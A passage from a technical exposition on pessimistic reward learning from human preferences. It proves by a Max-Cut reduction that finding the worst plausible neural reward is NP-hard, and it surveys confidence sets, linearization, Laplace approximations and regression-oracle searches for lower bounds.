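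The papers that call FREEHAND intractable replace its inner step with another minimization over the same kind of class. Kang and Oh drop the version space and add a penalty for moving away from the fitted reward $\hat r$. For a fixed policy, the step becomes

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \; J(\pi; r) - J(\mu_{\text{ref}}; r) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta_r(\tau_0,\tau_1) - \Delta_{\hat r}(\tau_0,\tau_1)|\,\big],$$

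where the last term averages over pairs of trajectories from the data. This is the version for an environment that the learner knows or can try out. Their main algorithm searches over value functions in place of rewards. Wang and Zhou use the same kind of penalty and search over rewards and models of the environment at once.

Both papers describe their methods as computationally tractable or efficient and run them with ordinary gradient training. But their theorems assume that the algorithm finds the exact minimum at every round. Wang and Zhou's error bound includes a term for stopping the policy updates after $T$ rounds, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but no term for an inner search that misses the minimum. In these papers, "tractable" means that the method can be written as a training loop, with no guarantee that the loop solves the inner problem in polynomial time.

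### Two features that nobody saw together

Suppose that a response can contain an anecdote ($x_1 = 1$), a statistic ($x_2 = 1$), both or neither. Let the reward be

$$r_w(x) = (w\cdot x)^2 = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2,$$

which is a network with one hidden unit that squares its input. The standard response contains neither feature and scores 0. Annotators compare it 1,000 times with a response that has only the anecdote and 1,000 times with one that has only the statistic. In both cases they prefer the added feature about 73% of the time, so the best fit has $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ close to 1. A radius of about 4 lets either of them move by about 0.2. Nobody has compared a response that contains both features.

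The policy always includes both, so $x = (1,1)$ and its reward is

$$(w_1 + w_2)^2 = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2.$$

The comparisons determine the first two terms but not the sign of the third. The data fit equally well whether an anecdote and a statistic reinforce each other or cancel out.

Training might return $w = (1,1)$, which gives the policy a reward of 4. For simplicity, let $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ vary independently between 0.8 and 1.2. Descent from the fit then lowers both weights to $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ and stops at a reward of 3.2, because any further decrease would leave the feasible set. The true minimum is 0, at $w = (1,-1)$, in a separate region of the set. To reach it, descent would have to move $w_2$ through zero, where the model predicts that annotators are indifferent to the statistic. The log-likelihood there is about 111 below that of the best fit, far outside the radius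 of 4.

More comparisons of the same kind raise this barrier but never eliminate the second region, because $w_2$ and $-w_2$ predict the same choices. The error can also lead the learner to a different policy. If the alternative is a policy known to have a reward of 2, a learner who trusts the figure of 3.2 would choose the policy with both features, while the max-min rule would choose the alternative.

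With two weights, we can fix this by running the search twice, once from $(1,1)$ and once from $(1,-1)$. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ combinations of signs, half of them redundant because flipping every sign leaves the reward unchanged. For 100 features, that leaves about $6\times10^{29}$ separate regions. This number alone does not prove that the problem is hard, because a linear program can also have exponentially many corners, and solvers find the best one without visiting them all.

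### A proof of NP-hardness

The proof below is an illustration written for this text, not a published theorem. It turns Max-Cut, a classic NP-hard problem, into a search for the worst reward. Max-Cut starts with a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. The goal is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Take any graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, and build a preference problem from it:

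1. Give responses one feature per vertex, and let $e_i$ be the response that has only feature $i$. The reward is again $(w\cdot x)^2$, and the standard response has no features.
2. Let the annotators compare each $e_i$ with the standard response, with results that fix $w_i^2 = 1$. Each weight is then $+1$ or $-1$.
3. Let the policy draw uniformly from the responses $e_i + e_j$, one for each edge. Such a response earns $(w_i+w_j)^2$, which is 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ.
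4. Read the signs as a split of the vertices into a positive and a negative group. Only edges inside a group earn anything.

If $\text{cut}(w)$ is the number of edges between the groups, the policy's value is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{edges } ij}(w_i+w_j)^2 = 4\left(1 - \frac{\text{cut}(w)}{m}\right).$$

The worst reward therefore corresponds to the largest cut. An algorithm that computed the worst value in polynomial time, even with an error of up to $1/m$, would also solve Max-Cut in polynomial time, so the inner minimization is NP-hard for this reward class.

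Fitting the reward to the preference data is easy. Setting every weight to 1 gives a perfect fit, and so does changing any of those weights to −1. The hardness comes entirely from finding the worst reward among the perfect fits.

The smallest interesting graph is a triangle. Its three vertices are features, which might be an anecdote, a statistic and a joke, and each response from the policy combines two of them. The fit with all weights equal to 1 gives the policy a reward of 4. Any split into two groups leaves at least two of the three vertices together, so at most two of the three pairs can cancel, and the policy's average under the worst reward is $4/3$. Finding the worst reward for each response separately would give an average of 0. This is a valid lower bound but too low, because no single reward in the class makes all three pairs cancel.

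### Noisy data, ReLU units and the choice of policy

Real comparisons never fix a weight exactly. Suppose that every reward in the version space has each $w_i^2$ at or above $1-\varepsilon$, and that all the exact combinations of signs remain in the set. An edge inside a group then earns at least $4(1-\varepsilon)$. If the best split leaves $k$ edges inside the groups, the worst value lies between $4(1-\varepsilon)k/m$ and $4k/m$. For $\varepsilon < 1/m$ these intervals do not overlap for different values of $k$, so the worst value still reveals the largest cut. A version space defined by the likelihood meets this condition after a polynomial number of comparisons. If annotators prefer each $e_i$ to the standard response three times in four, about $9\zeta m^2$ comparisons per feature are enough at radius $\zeta$. (That win rate sets $w_i^2$ to $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ instead of 1, which only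 rescales the rewards.)

More slack does not necessarily make the problem easier. If every $w_i^2$ can vary independently, as in the example with two features, the worst value is exactly $4(1-\varepsilon)k/m$ for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, so computing it is just as hard at a slack of 0.2.

Squaring is an unusual operation in a reward model. The more common rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units with opposite weights compute an absolute value:

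$$|w\cdot x| = \max(0, w\cdot x) + \max(0, -w\cdot x).$$

With this reward, the comparisons fix each $|w_i|$ at 1, and the response for an edge gets a reward of 2 or 0. The rest of the proof is the same with 2 in place of 4. The comparisons can also force the two units to have opposite weights, so this constraint need not be built into the network. Suppose that a feature can also take the value $-1$, and that annotators like $-e_i$ as much as $e_i$. The response $e_i$ requires a unit with a positive weight on feature $i$, and $-e_i$ requires one with a negative weight. Two units without biases can meet both requirements only if their weights are opposite. The problem is therefore already hard for an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden units.

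The same difficulty affects the choice between policies. If we add one response with known reward $c$, the learner can choose the edge policy, the known response or a random mixture of the two. The worst value of a mixture is the weighted average of $c$ and the edge policy's worst value, so the max-min rule selects the edge policy exactly when its worst value is above $c$. An algorithm that made this choice quickly for every $c$ could be used to find the largest cut. This proof needs only two policies and their mixtures, and searching over large sets of policies can add further difficulties.

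The replacement steps proposed by Kang and Oh and by Wang and Zhou are also hard to compute for the same graphs. If the data pairs contain only the responses $e_i$ and the standard one, every combination of signs has a penalty of zero. A large enough $\lambda$ then holds each $w_i^2$ at 1, and the minimization is Max-Cut again. (In a single-step problem, value functions and rewards are the same, so this applies to Kang and Oh's main algorithm too.) In experiments, both methods perform comparably to existing ones, Kang and Oh's on continuous control tasks and Wang and Zhou's on eight simulated robotics tasks. These results are evidence that gradient training on such objectives gives useful policies, but they do not show that it finds the worst reward.

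The difficulty disappears if the comparisons cover the responses the policy produces. If annotators also compare each response $e_i + e_j$ with the standard one, the results show whether the two signs agree. Every reward left in the set then gives the policy the same value, so the fitted reward already gives the worst-case value. The hard instances are policies whose responses combine features in ways that nobody has compared, which are also the policies that pessimism is meant to guard against.

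### A lower bound that is easy to compute

NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast and exact on every instance, but a cautious learner might need only a lower bound on the true minimum. For squared rewards, a convex relaxation gives a good one. A squared reward can be written as $(w\cdot x)^2 = x^\top W x$ with $W = ww^\top$. The policy's value is linear in $W$, and the comparisons require each diagonal entry of $W$ to be 1. The only non-convex condition is that $W$ must have rank one, meaning that it comes from a single vector $w$. Replacing that condition with $x^\top W x \ge 0$ for all $x$ gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle in polynomial time.

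For the triangle, the solution has $-1/2$ in every off-diagonal entry. Each pair of features then earns $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the lower bound is 1, while the true worst value is $4/3$. They differ because the relaxed class contains averages of the original rewards, and these averages can lower the worst value, as they did for the ornate answer in the previous section.

Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995 that the largest cut is at least 0.878 times this program's estimate of it. In the units of the example, the lower bound is therefore at most 0.49 below the true worst reward, on a scale where the fitted reward gives 4. A bound this close could be good enough to rank many policies.

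No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor better than 0.878 unless P = NP. In 2007, Subhash Khot and three colleagues showed that improving on this factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of a certain constraint problem, is true. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that, as a consequence, it is NP-hard to approximate a range of optimization problems even slightly better than semidefinite programs do. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof together with results on optimal approximation thresholds.

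The worst reward is harder to approximate than the factor of 0.878 suggests, because it depends on the uncut edges, which can be very few when the largest cut contains nearly all edges. By the 2007 result, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose worst reward is about 0.04 from graphs whose worst reward is about 0.25. As these two values approach zero, the ratio between them grows without limit, so no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the worst reward to within any constant factor unless P = NP. An additive error of half a unit is still achievable.

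This bound depends on the algebra of squares. In a deep network, the reward is not a linear function of any comparably small matrix, so the method does not apply directly.

### Older results on training and verifying networks

Two well-known groups of hardness results concern related problems. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, 1992) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights lets a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit classify a given set of examples correctly. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and belongs to NP.) *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Surbhi Goel and colleagues, 2021) strengthened this by showing that minimizing the squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU, and that with two or more it is NP-hard even when some weights fit the data perfectly. In 2023,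 Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs, provided that the number of hidden units can grow.

These theorems show that FREEHAND's first step, finding the best-fitting reward, is also hard in the worst case. They do not cover what happens after someone has found a good fit. The Max-Cut construction does, because it makes finding a fit trivial and leaves only the problem of choosing among fits. A routine that could fit every possible weighted dataset would be much more powerful than one that fits the dataset in this construction, and what it could achieve is a separate question.

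The other group concerns verification, which means checking that a trained network produces no forbidden output for any input in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The inner minimization searches over weights for fixed inputs, rather than over inputs for fixed weights, so the hardness of one problem does not immediately imply the hardness of the other.

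The two searches share a source of difficulty. On any input, each ReLU is either on or off. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and one knows which units are on for every relevant response. The reward is then linear in the remaining weights, and the inner minimization becomes a convex program of the kind described in the previous section. One can solve the whole problem exactly by trying every on-off pattern and keeping the lowest value.

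The maximum number of patterns grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 responses, two features and no biases, each unit has at most 2,000 patterns, so exact search for a network with two units requires solving at most four million convex programs. With ten features, the limit for each unit is about $5\times10^{21}$. Exact search is therefore realistic only for very small networks with very few features. In the Max-Cut construction, the number of units stays at one or two, but the number of features grows with the graph.

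Practical solvers try to avoid checking most of the patterns. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whose $2^{300}$ patterns are far too many to list. A good solver can therefore handle some useful instances of an NP-complete problem. However, modern reward models have millions of times as many weights as those networks.

### Why easy training does not make the search easy

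Training is routine in practice even though it is NP-hard in theory. There are several reasons to doubt that the search for the worst reward is routine as well.

Training only requires gradient descent to reach one good fit, and a large network usually has a vast number of them. In the Max-Cut construction, all $2^n$ combinations of signs fit the training data equally well, but sometimes only a few of them give the lowest value.

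Success is also easier to recognize in training than in a search for the worst reward. The training loss cannot fall below zero, and one can measure accuracy on held-out comparisons. The search has no such reference point. When descent stops at 3.2 in the example with two features, nothing in the run indicates that another region contains a reward of 0. Further runs might find a lower value, but even a hundred runs that end at 3.2 would not prove that 3.2 is the minimum.

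Extra width is a more complicated matter, because it can make the search easier. Add a second squaring unit with weights $u$, so that the reward becomes $(w\cdot x)^2 + (u\cdot x)^2$. The comparisons now fix only the sum $w_2^2 + u_2^2$ for the statistic. Start from the old fit, $w = (1,1)$ and $u = (0,0)$, and rotate the pair $(w_2, u_2)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ along a circle:

$$w_2 = \cos\theta,\quad u_2 = \sin\theta,\qquad (1+\cos\theta)^2 + \sin^2\theta = 2 + 2\cos\theta.$$

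The fit stays perfect throughout, while the policy's reward falls smoothly from 4 to 0. The barrier between the two regions has disappeared.

This is part of a general pattern for squaring units. Nicolas Boumal, Vladislav Voroninski and Afonso Bandeira proved in 2016 that a search of this kind has no false minima for almost every weighting of the edges, once the number of units exceeds roughly $\sqrt{2n}$. For 100 features, 14 units are enough. Descent then finds the minimum of the semidefinite program, which for the triangle is 1 rather than $4/3$. Widening the network makes the worst case easier to compute, but it also admits more rewards, which makes the lower bound more pessimistic.

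The proof of NP-hardness therefore applies to narrow networks, and extending it to wide ones would require a new argument. Width does not necessarily make the worst case easier to find, however. If the example with two features uses absolute values instead of squares, a path from the fit to the worst reward still exists, but the policy's reward stays constant at 2 along the first half of one such path, so descent has no slope to follow there. The theorem for squaring units relies on their link to semidefinite programs, and ReLU networks have no such link in general.

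### The assumption that P ≠ NP

All these hardness results are conditional on P ≠ NP, an assumption worth checking given recent advances in mathematics by AI. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, treated P versus NP as still open on November 28, 2026. They also point out that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use. The inner minimization could then have a polynomial-time algorithm and still be impractical to solve.

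Recent results favor the usual belief that P ≠ NP. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long considered a warm-up for it. Basu and Sabin quote his later remark that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Given such a proof, the Max-Cut construction would show unconditionally that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the worst reward for every instance, even with one hidden unit.

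The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger and less secure assumption than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved it, and independent researchers were examining the result (Science Official, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026). Some of the running-time lower bounds from Goel and colleagues assume a variant that implies the hypothesis, so those bounds lose their support if the disproof is correct. The trade-off between data and time that Blanc and colleagues derived by assuming that NP requires exponential time would also need to be re-examined. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, since they exclude polynomial-time algorithms but allow ones that are slower than polynomial and faster than exponential.

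### Are trained reward models hard instances?

Although Max-Cut is NP-hard, it has many easy instances. If a graph has no cycle of odd length, some cut includes every edge, and a simple pass through the graph finds it. If a graph can be drawn without crossing edges, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest cut. A preference problem built from either kind of graph would be easy too, even though its feasible set may have as many separate regions as a hard problem's.

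Showing that the search is typically hard would require an average-case result, meaning a proof that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of datasets, networks and policies drawn from a specified distribution. No such result appears to be known for reward models, and the papers that call the problem intractable do not contain one. The Max-Cut construction does not show typical hardness, because its comparisons and policy are selected to encode a chosen graph.

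Researchers could get partial evidence from networks small enough for exact search by comparing the true worst reward with the value that gradient descent finds, and tracking how the gap changes as the networks grow. On large reward models, any plausible reward found by search gives only an upper bound on the worst value. Measuring how far that bound is from the true worst value would also require a reasonably tight lower bound, and no known method provides one for a network the size of a language model.

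## Why is there no formula for the set of plausible neural rewards?

Finding the worst reward would be easier if the version space had a known shape, like the ellipsoid used for linear rewards. For a neural reward model, the version space has an exact definition but no known shape. Computing a network's log-likelihood on the comparisons shows whether it belongs to the set. With a million comparisons, this takes two million evaluations of the network, which is less work than one pass of training. But the check covers only one network at a time. There is no known formula for the set's boundary or for the lowest value a policy can have under the rewards in it.

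Testing many networks with random weights does not help, because almost none of them fit the data. The radius is also hard to choose, because it must be large enough to keep the true reward in the set and small enough to exclude some rewards.

### What the ellipsoid requires

The ellipsoid comes from treating the log-likelihood as a quadratic function of the weights around the best fit. This works if the quadratic is accurate across the whole version space, its matrix of second derivatives is invertible, and a theorem bounds how far the true reward's log-likelihood can fall below that of the best fit. Large networks usually meet none of these conditions.

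For a network, that matrix is replaced by the Fisher information, which is a sum with one rank-one term per comparison, so its rank cannot exceed the number of comparisons. With ten million weights and one million comparisons, at least nine million directions carry no information, so the ellipsoid extends infinitely far along each of them. More data would not make the matrix invertible. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) points out that the Fisher information of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. One reason is that doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

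That flat direction is harmless, because the reward function stays the same along it. Other flat directions, such as the circular path in the previous section, leave the fit unchanged but alter the scores of responses that nobody compared. An ellipsoid is also a single connected region around one fit, so it misses any separate region of equally good fits, such as the one with $w = (1,-1)$ in the anecdote-and-statistic example.

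The missing theorem is one Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. In a regular model with $d$ free parameters, the distribution of twice the gap in log-likelihood between the best fit and the truth approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom as data accumulate. Half of the chi-squared distribution's 95% point is then a suitable radius, which is 3.0 for two parameters. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* stresses that in smooth models this limit is the same wherever the true parameter lies, so one can look up the radius without knowing that parameter. At singular points the limit need not be chi-squared.

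*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews many ways in which Wilks' theorem can fail. It can fail, for example, in networks with more hidden units than they need. A surplus unit with an output weight of zero can have any input weights, so the fit can use whichever of a continuum of input weights best matches the noise. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) notes that the gap can then grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the sample size. Any fixed radius would eventually exclude the truth. The paper derives a limiting distribution, but only for suitably bounded weights.

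*Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (2023) gives a more hopeful result for one prediction at a time. It proves that, under "suitable assumptions", the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, even when parameters outnumber data points. The 95% radius would then be 1.9 for a network of any size. According to the paper, the intervals may have inaccurate coverage if the assumptions fail. An interval for one prediction chosen in advance is also not enough for pessimism. The learner's choice of policy depends on the data, so the lower bound must hold for all candidate policies at once.

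### How large the radius has to be

Theorists usually get a bound that holds for everything at once by counting the members of the class. Take any fixed reward $r$ and the true reward $r^*$. Averaged over the datasets that $r^*$ could generate, the likelihood ratio $e^{L(r)-L(r^*)}$ is exactly 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Adding up these probabilities over a class with $M$ members gives

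$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) \le \log\frac{M}{\delta} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

so a radius of $\log(M/\delta)$ keeps the truth in the version space. This is a union bound. For infinite classes, the bracketing number or the closely related covering number replaces $M$. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, note that the bracketing number of a finite class is at most the size of the class.

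Zhan and colleagues call the constant in FREEHAND's radius universal but give no value for it, so one cannot compute the radius from their theorem. *Safety by Design* (2026), which studies bandit problems with limits on cost, still uses the same basic approach, applying a union bound over the whole class when rewards and costs are nonlinear.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do give explicit constants. Their version space contains value functions instead of rewards, and it limits each function's estimated squared Bellman error to

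$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + 39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}.$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible value, $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, $n$ is the number of samples, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how far the class is from containing the truth.

A network with ten million one-bit weights gives a class of at most $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ members, and the natural logarithm of that number is 6.93 million. With $V = 1$, a million samples and a class that contains the truth, the radius is $139 \times 6.93 \approx 960$, even without counting the policies. The predictions and targets all lie between 0 and 1, so no squared error can exceed 1. The version space is therefore the whole class, and the worst case over it is the same as it would be with no data.

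A smaller constant would not fix this. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats general preference models in an appendix, with a radius of $2\log(2M/\delta)$ plus much smaller terms. The union bound derived above has a constant of 1. The table applies all three to the same network and a million samples, with rewards between 0 and 5 for the union bound.

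| Radius | Constant | Slack per sample | Largest possible gap per sample | Samples needed to exclude anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 139 | 960 | 1 | 960 million |
| Das and colleagues | 2 | 13.9 | 1 | 13.9 million |
| Union bound on the likelihood | 1 | 6.9 | 5 | 1.4 million |

Even in the best case, the learner needs more than a million comparisons before the bound can exclude any member of the class. Weights of 16 bits would multiply these sample sizes by 16. Counting weight settings overstates the size of the class, because many settings give nearly the same function. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky showed in 2017 that one can instead bound covering numbers using the magnitudes of the weights, but such bounds are usually still too loose to be informative about large networks.

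The last term in the formula of Xie and colleagues does not shrink as the sample grows, so if $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is above $1/39$, or about 0.026, the radius exceeds 1 for every sample size. The learner also has to know $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ to set the radius, which the paper describes as a common feature of version-space algorithms.

### A radius that does not grow with the network

One can avoid the union bound by splitting the data. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, construct a confidence set that is valid at any sample size without regularity conditions. For preference data the steps are:

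1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves.
2. Fit a reward $\hat r_1$ to one half by any method.
3. On the other half, compute the log-likelihood $L_0$ and keep every reward $r$ in the class with $L_0(r) \ge L_0(\hat r_1) - \log(1/\alpha)$.

The set contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 95% confidence the slack is 3.0, whatever the size of the network. The proof applies the Markov step above to $\hat r_1$ alone, because the second half of the data did not influence $\hat r_1$.

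A valid confidence set for neural rewards therefore exists if the true reward is in the class and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. But the construction gives no formula for the set's shape, and the set can be very large. In a high-dimensional example with normally distributed data, Wasserman and colleagues find that the set's radius is about twice that of the classical set. For richer classes, their bound on the set's diameter includes a term that grows with the bracketing number, so the bound depends on the size of the class.

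Suppose that the second half contains 10,000 comparisons and that $\hat r_1$ has an average loss of 0.55 on them, or 5,500 in total. The set then contains every reward with a total loss of up to 5,503. A network that has memorized all 10,000 labels has a loss near zero, so it is in the set whatever scores it gives to other responses. If the class is flexible enough to combine memorized labels with any scores elsewhere, the worst case for a policy that produces new responses is the lowest score allowed. FREEHAND's version space has the same weakness. A smaller radius cannot remove such networks, because they fit the data best, so only restricting the class can exclude them.

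A prior can also reduce the radius. Wasserman and colleagues mention a set that uses all the data and compares each reward's likelihood with the average likelihood under a prior, a probability distribution over rewards fixed before seeing the data. They note that the average is typically intractable for irregular models. But it cannot be less than the fitted reward's likelihood multiplied by its prior probability $p(\hat r)$, so a slack of

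$$\log\frac{1}{p(\hat r)} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

is always enough. If a code chosen in advance describes the fitted reward in 100,000 bits, as it might for a small update to a pretrained model, this comes to about 69,000. Spread over a million comparisons, that is 0.07 each, while a reward that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.69 each. Such a radius can exclude poor fits, although memorizing networks remain in the set if the class contains them.

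These guarantees of universal inference require a correct model, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses. When the model is wrong, ensuring that the set still contains the best approximation to the truth takes either strong additional conditions or changes to the method, according to *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025). The paper also finds that the set can then be extremely conservative. A wrong model is a real concern with preference data, because annotators with different tastes may not jointly follow any Bradley–Terry model.

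### Freezing everything except the last layer

Researchers often replace the general set, which has no usable shape, with a simpler one. The simplest choice is the ellipsoid for a linear reward head, which takes the output of the network's frozen earlier layers as known features.

For this ellipsoid, coverage is proved under the assumption that the true reward is linear in the frozen features. Das and colleagues give one such theorem. They start from a likelihood set with explicit constants, taken from earlier work on logistic bandits, whose radius is

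$$10\,d\log\!\Big(\frac{SN}{4d}+e\Big) + 2(e-2+S)\log\frac1\delta$$

for $d$ features, $N$ comparisons and weights of length at most $S$. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons, $S=5$ and 95% confidence, this is about 143,500, or 1.4 per comparison. The reward that scores every response equally loses only 0.69 per comparison, so it stays in the set whatever the annotators chose. With a million comparisons the slack falls to 0.23 each, which can exclude that reward if the best fit is good enough. Wilks' theorem would suggest a radius of only about 2,100, but that number is a large-sample approximation and the larger one is a guarantee.

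Turning the likelihood set into an ellipsoid loosens the bound further, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. Das and colleagues' bound multiplies the square root of the radius by at least $2+2S$, which is 12 in this example, and includes an unspecified constant.

Miao and colleagues make the much weaker assumption that some number $B$ bounds the squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. Such a number always exists if the true weights do, so the assumption doesn't determine which $B$ to use. They replace $\sqrt B$ with a coefficient that they tune. The result may be a useful penalty, but nothing guarantees that the corresponding set contains the true reward.

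*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) relaxes the assumption of known features by allowing an error in the features of each comparison, but it still assumes that a true linear weight vector exists. Developers often learn the features from the same comparisons that they would use to build the ellipsoid, which the standard theorems do not allow for. Learning the features on one half of the data and building the ellipsoid on the other would solve that problem, but it would not ensure that the true reward is linear in those features.

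### Linearizing around the trained weights

Another approach keeps all the weights but replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$r_\theta(\tau) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(\tau) + \nabla_\theta r_{\hat\theta}(\tau)\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The gradient now serves as the feature vector, and the regularized ellipsoid formula applies once more.

The linearized formula fails badly in the example with an anecdote and a statistic. To first order, a change in the policy's reward is twice the change in the anecdote's score plus twice the change in the statistic's score. The data measure both scores precisely, so at a radius of 4 the formula subtracts only 0.57 from the fitted reward of 4. This gives a lower bound of 3.43, while the true worst reward is 0. Adding the second squaring unit does not change the formula's bound, because the gradient with respect to that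 unit is zero at the fitted weights. The formula therefore misses the path of perfect fits that this unit creates.

Coverage has been proved for some very wide networks. Dongruo Zhou, Lihong Li and Quanquan Gu showed in 2020 that if a network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights, an ellipsoid built from its gradients is valid up to a small error. Training barely moves the weights of such a network, so its gradient features hardly change and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Arun Verma and colleagues extended this kind of result to pairwise preferences in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2025). The required width is a polynomial in the amount of data and other quantities, and it far exceeds the width of networks in use. For ordinary reward models, which learn their features, coverage has not been proved.

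### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the weights as random and approximates their posterior, which is their distribution given the data and a prior, by a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. Its covariance is $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the loss's curvature matrix and $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity, comes from the prior. The smallest region that holds 95% of this distribution is again an ellipsoid.

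The width of the ellipsoid depends only on $\lambda$ in directions where the data carry no information. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the ellipsoid ten times as wide in those directions. There are nine million of them, so the lower bound may depend more on the prior than on the comparisons.

In regular models with plenty of data, a 95% region of the posterior also contains the truth in about 95% of repeated experiments. This requires an invertible Fisher information. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists deep networks among the singular models, which use a different approximation, due to Sumio Watanabe. The usual formula for the average likelihood under the prior contains a penalty of $\tfrac d2\log n$. For ten million weights and a million comparisons, this is about 69 million, a hundred times the total loss of a reward that scores everything equally.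 Watanabe's formula replaces $d/2$ with a coefficient that can be much smaller. The Laplace approximation, a normal distribution around one set of weights, can therefore greatly misjudge how many other weights fit the data, and a region built from it for a neural reward model is not guaranteed to contain the true reward.

Sampling from the exact posterior would avoid the normal approximation. Feng and Fu describe posterior sampling as more tractable than methods based on confidence sets, but they use it for exploration, where one plausible function per round is enough. Pessimism requires the worst plausible function, which may be extremely rare. In the Max-Cut construction with 100 features, if only one split of the vertices gives the lowest value, a random draw finds it with probability about $1.6\times10^{-30}$.

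## Does a reliable way of fitting reward models remove the difficulty?

Developers often fit reward models, so theorists ask whether a fitting routine could also find the worst reward. They assume a regression oracle, a perfectly reliable fitting routine, and count how often a method calls it. A modest number of calls gives a valid lower bound on a policy's value, and the max-min rule keeps its statistical guarantee. But the method adds artificial data to the real comparisons, and fitting the combined data can be NP-hard even when fitting the real comparisons alone is easy.

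### One artificial example with an impossibly low score

Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles*, gave the simplest method. They studied contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a numerical reward. Their version space contains every function whose squared error on past data is within $\beta$ of the best fit. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the goal is the lowest score any function in the version space gives to one response $x$. The search has five steps:

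1. Fit the real data and record the loss, $R_{\min}$.
2. Add one artificial example, the response $x$ with a label of −1. This label is lower than any score in the class.
3. Choose a weight $w$ for the artificial example and refit. A larger weight lowers the score of $x$ and worsens the fit to the real data.
4. Compute the loss on the real data alone. If it is above $R_{\min}+\beta$, the weight is too large. Otherwise the weight can increase.
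5. Halve the interval of possible weights and repeat until the scores at its two ends differ by at most $\alpha$, or until the weights are too close together for the difference to matter.

The interval of weights starts at 0 and ends at $\beta/\alpha$. To see why this is wide enough, let $\phi(z)$ be the lowest loss on the real data among functions that give $x$ the score $z$. If the class is convex, $\phi$ is convex too. The artificial example adds $\tfrac w2(z+1)^2$ to the loss, so the refit settles at a score $z_w$ where the two slopes balance:

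$$-\phi'(z_w) = w\,(z_w+1) \ge w.$$

At $w=\beta/\alpha$, lowering the score by more than $\alpha$ would raise the loss by more than $\beta$, so the lowest score in the version space is at most $\alpha$ below $z_w$.

Foster and colleagues prove that, for a convex class that contains its pointwise limits, the search finds the lowest score to within $\alpha$ after $O(\log(1/\alpha))$ calls. For $\alpha = 0.01$, their proof gives at most 17 halvings.

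The same idea works for preference data if the artificial example is a comparison in which the response loses to the reference answer. The call count above is for squared error, but the argument from the convexity of $\phi$ also applies here. In the earlier example, the ornate answer beat the standard one in both comparisons, and scores could range from −5 to 5. The table shows a search with a radius of 3.

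| Weight of the artificial loss | Refitted score of the ornate answer | Increase in loss on the real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.39 | 3.21 (too far) |
| 4 | −0.69 | 2.18 |
| 6 | −1.10 | 2.76 |
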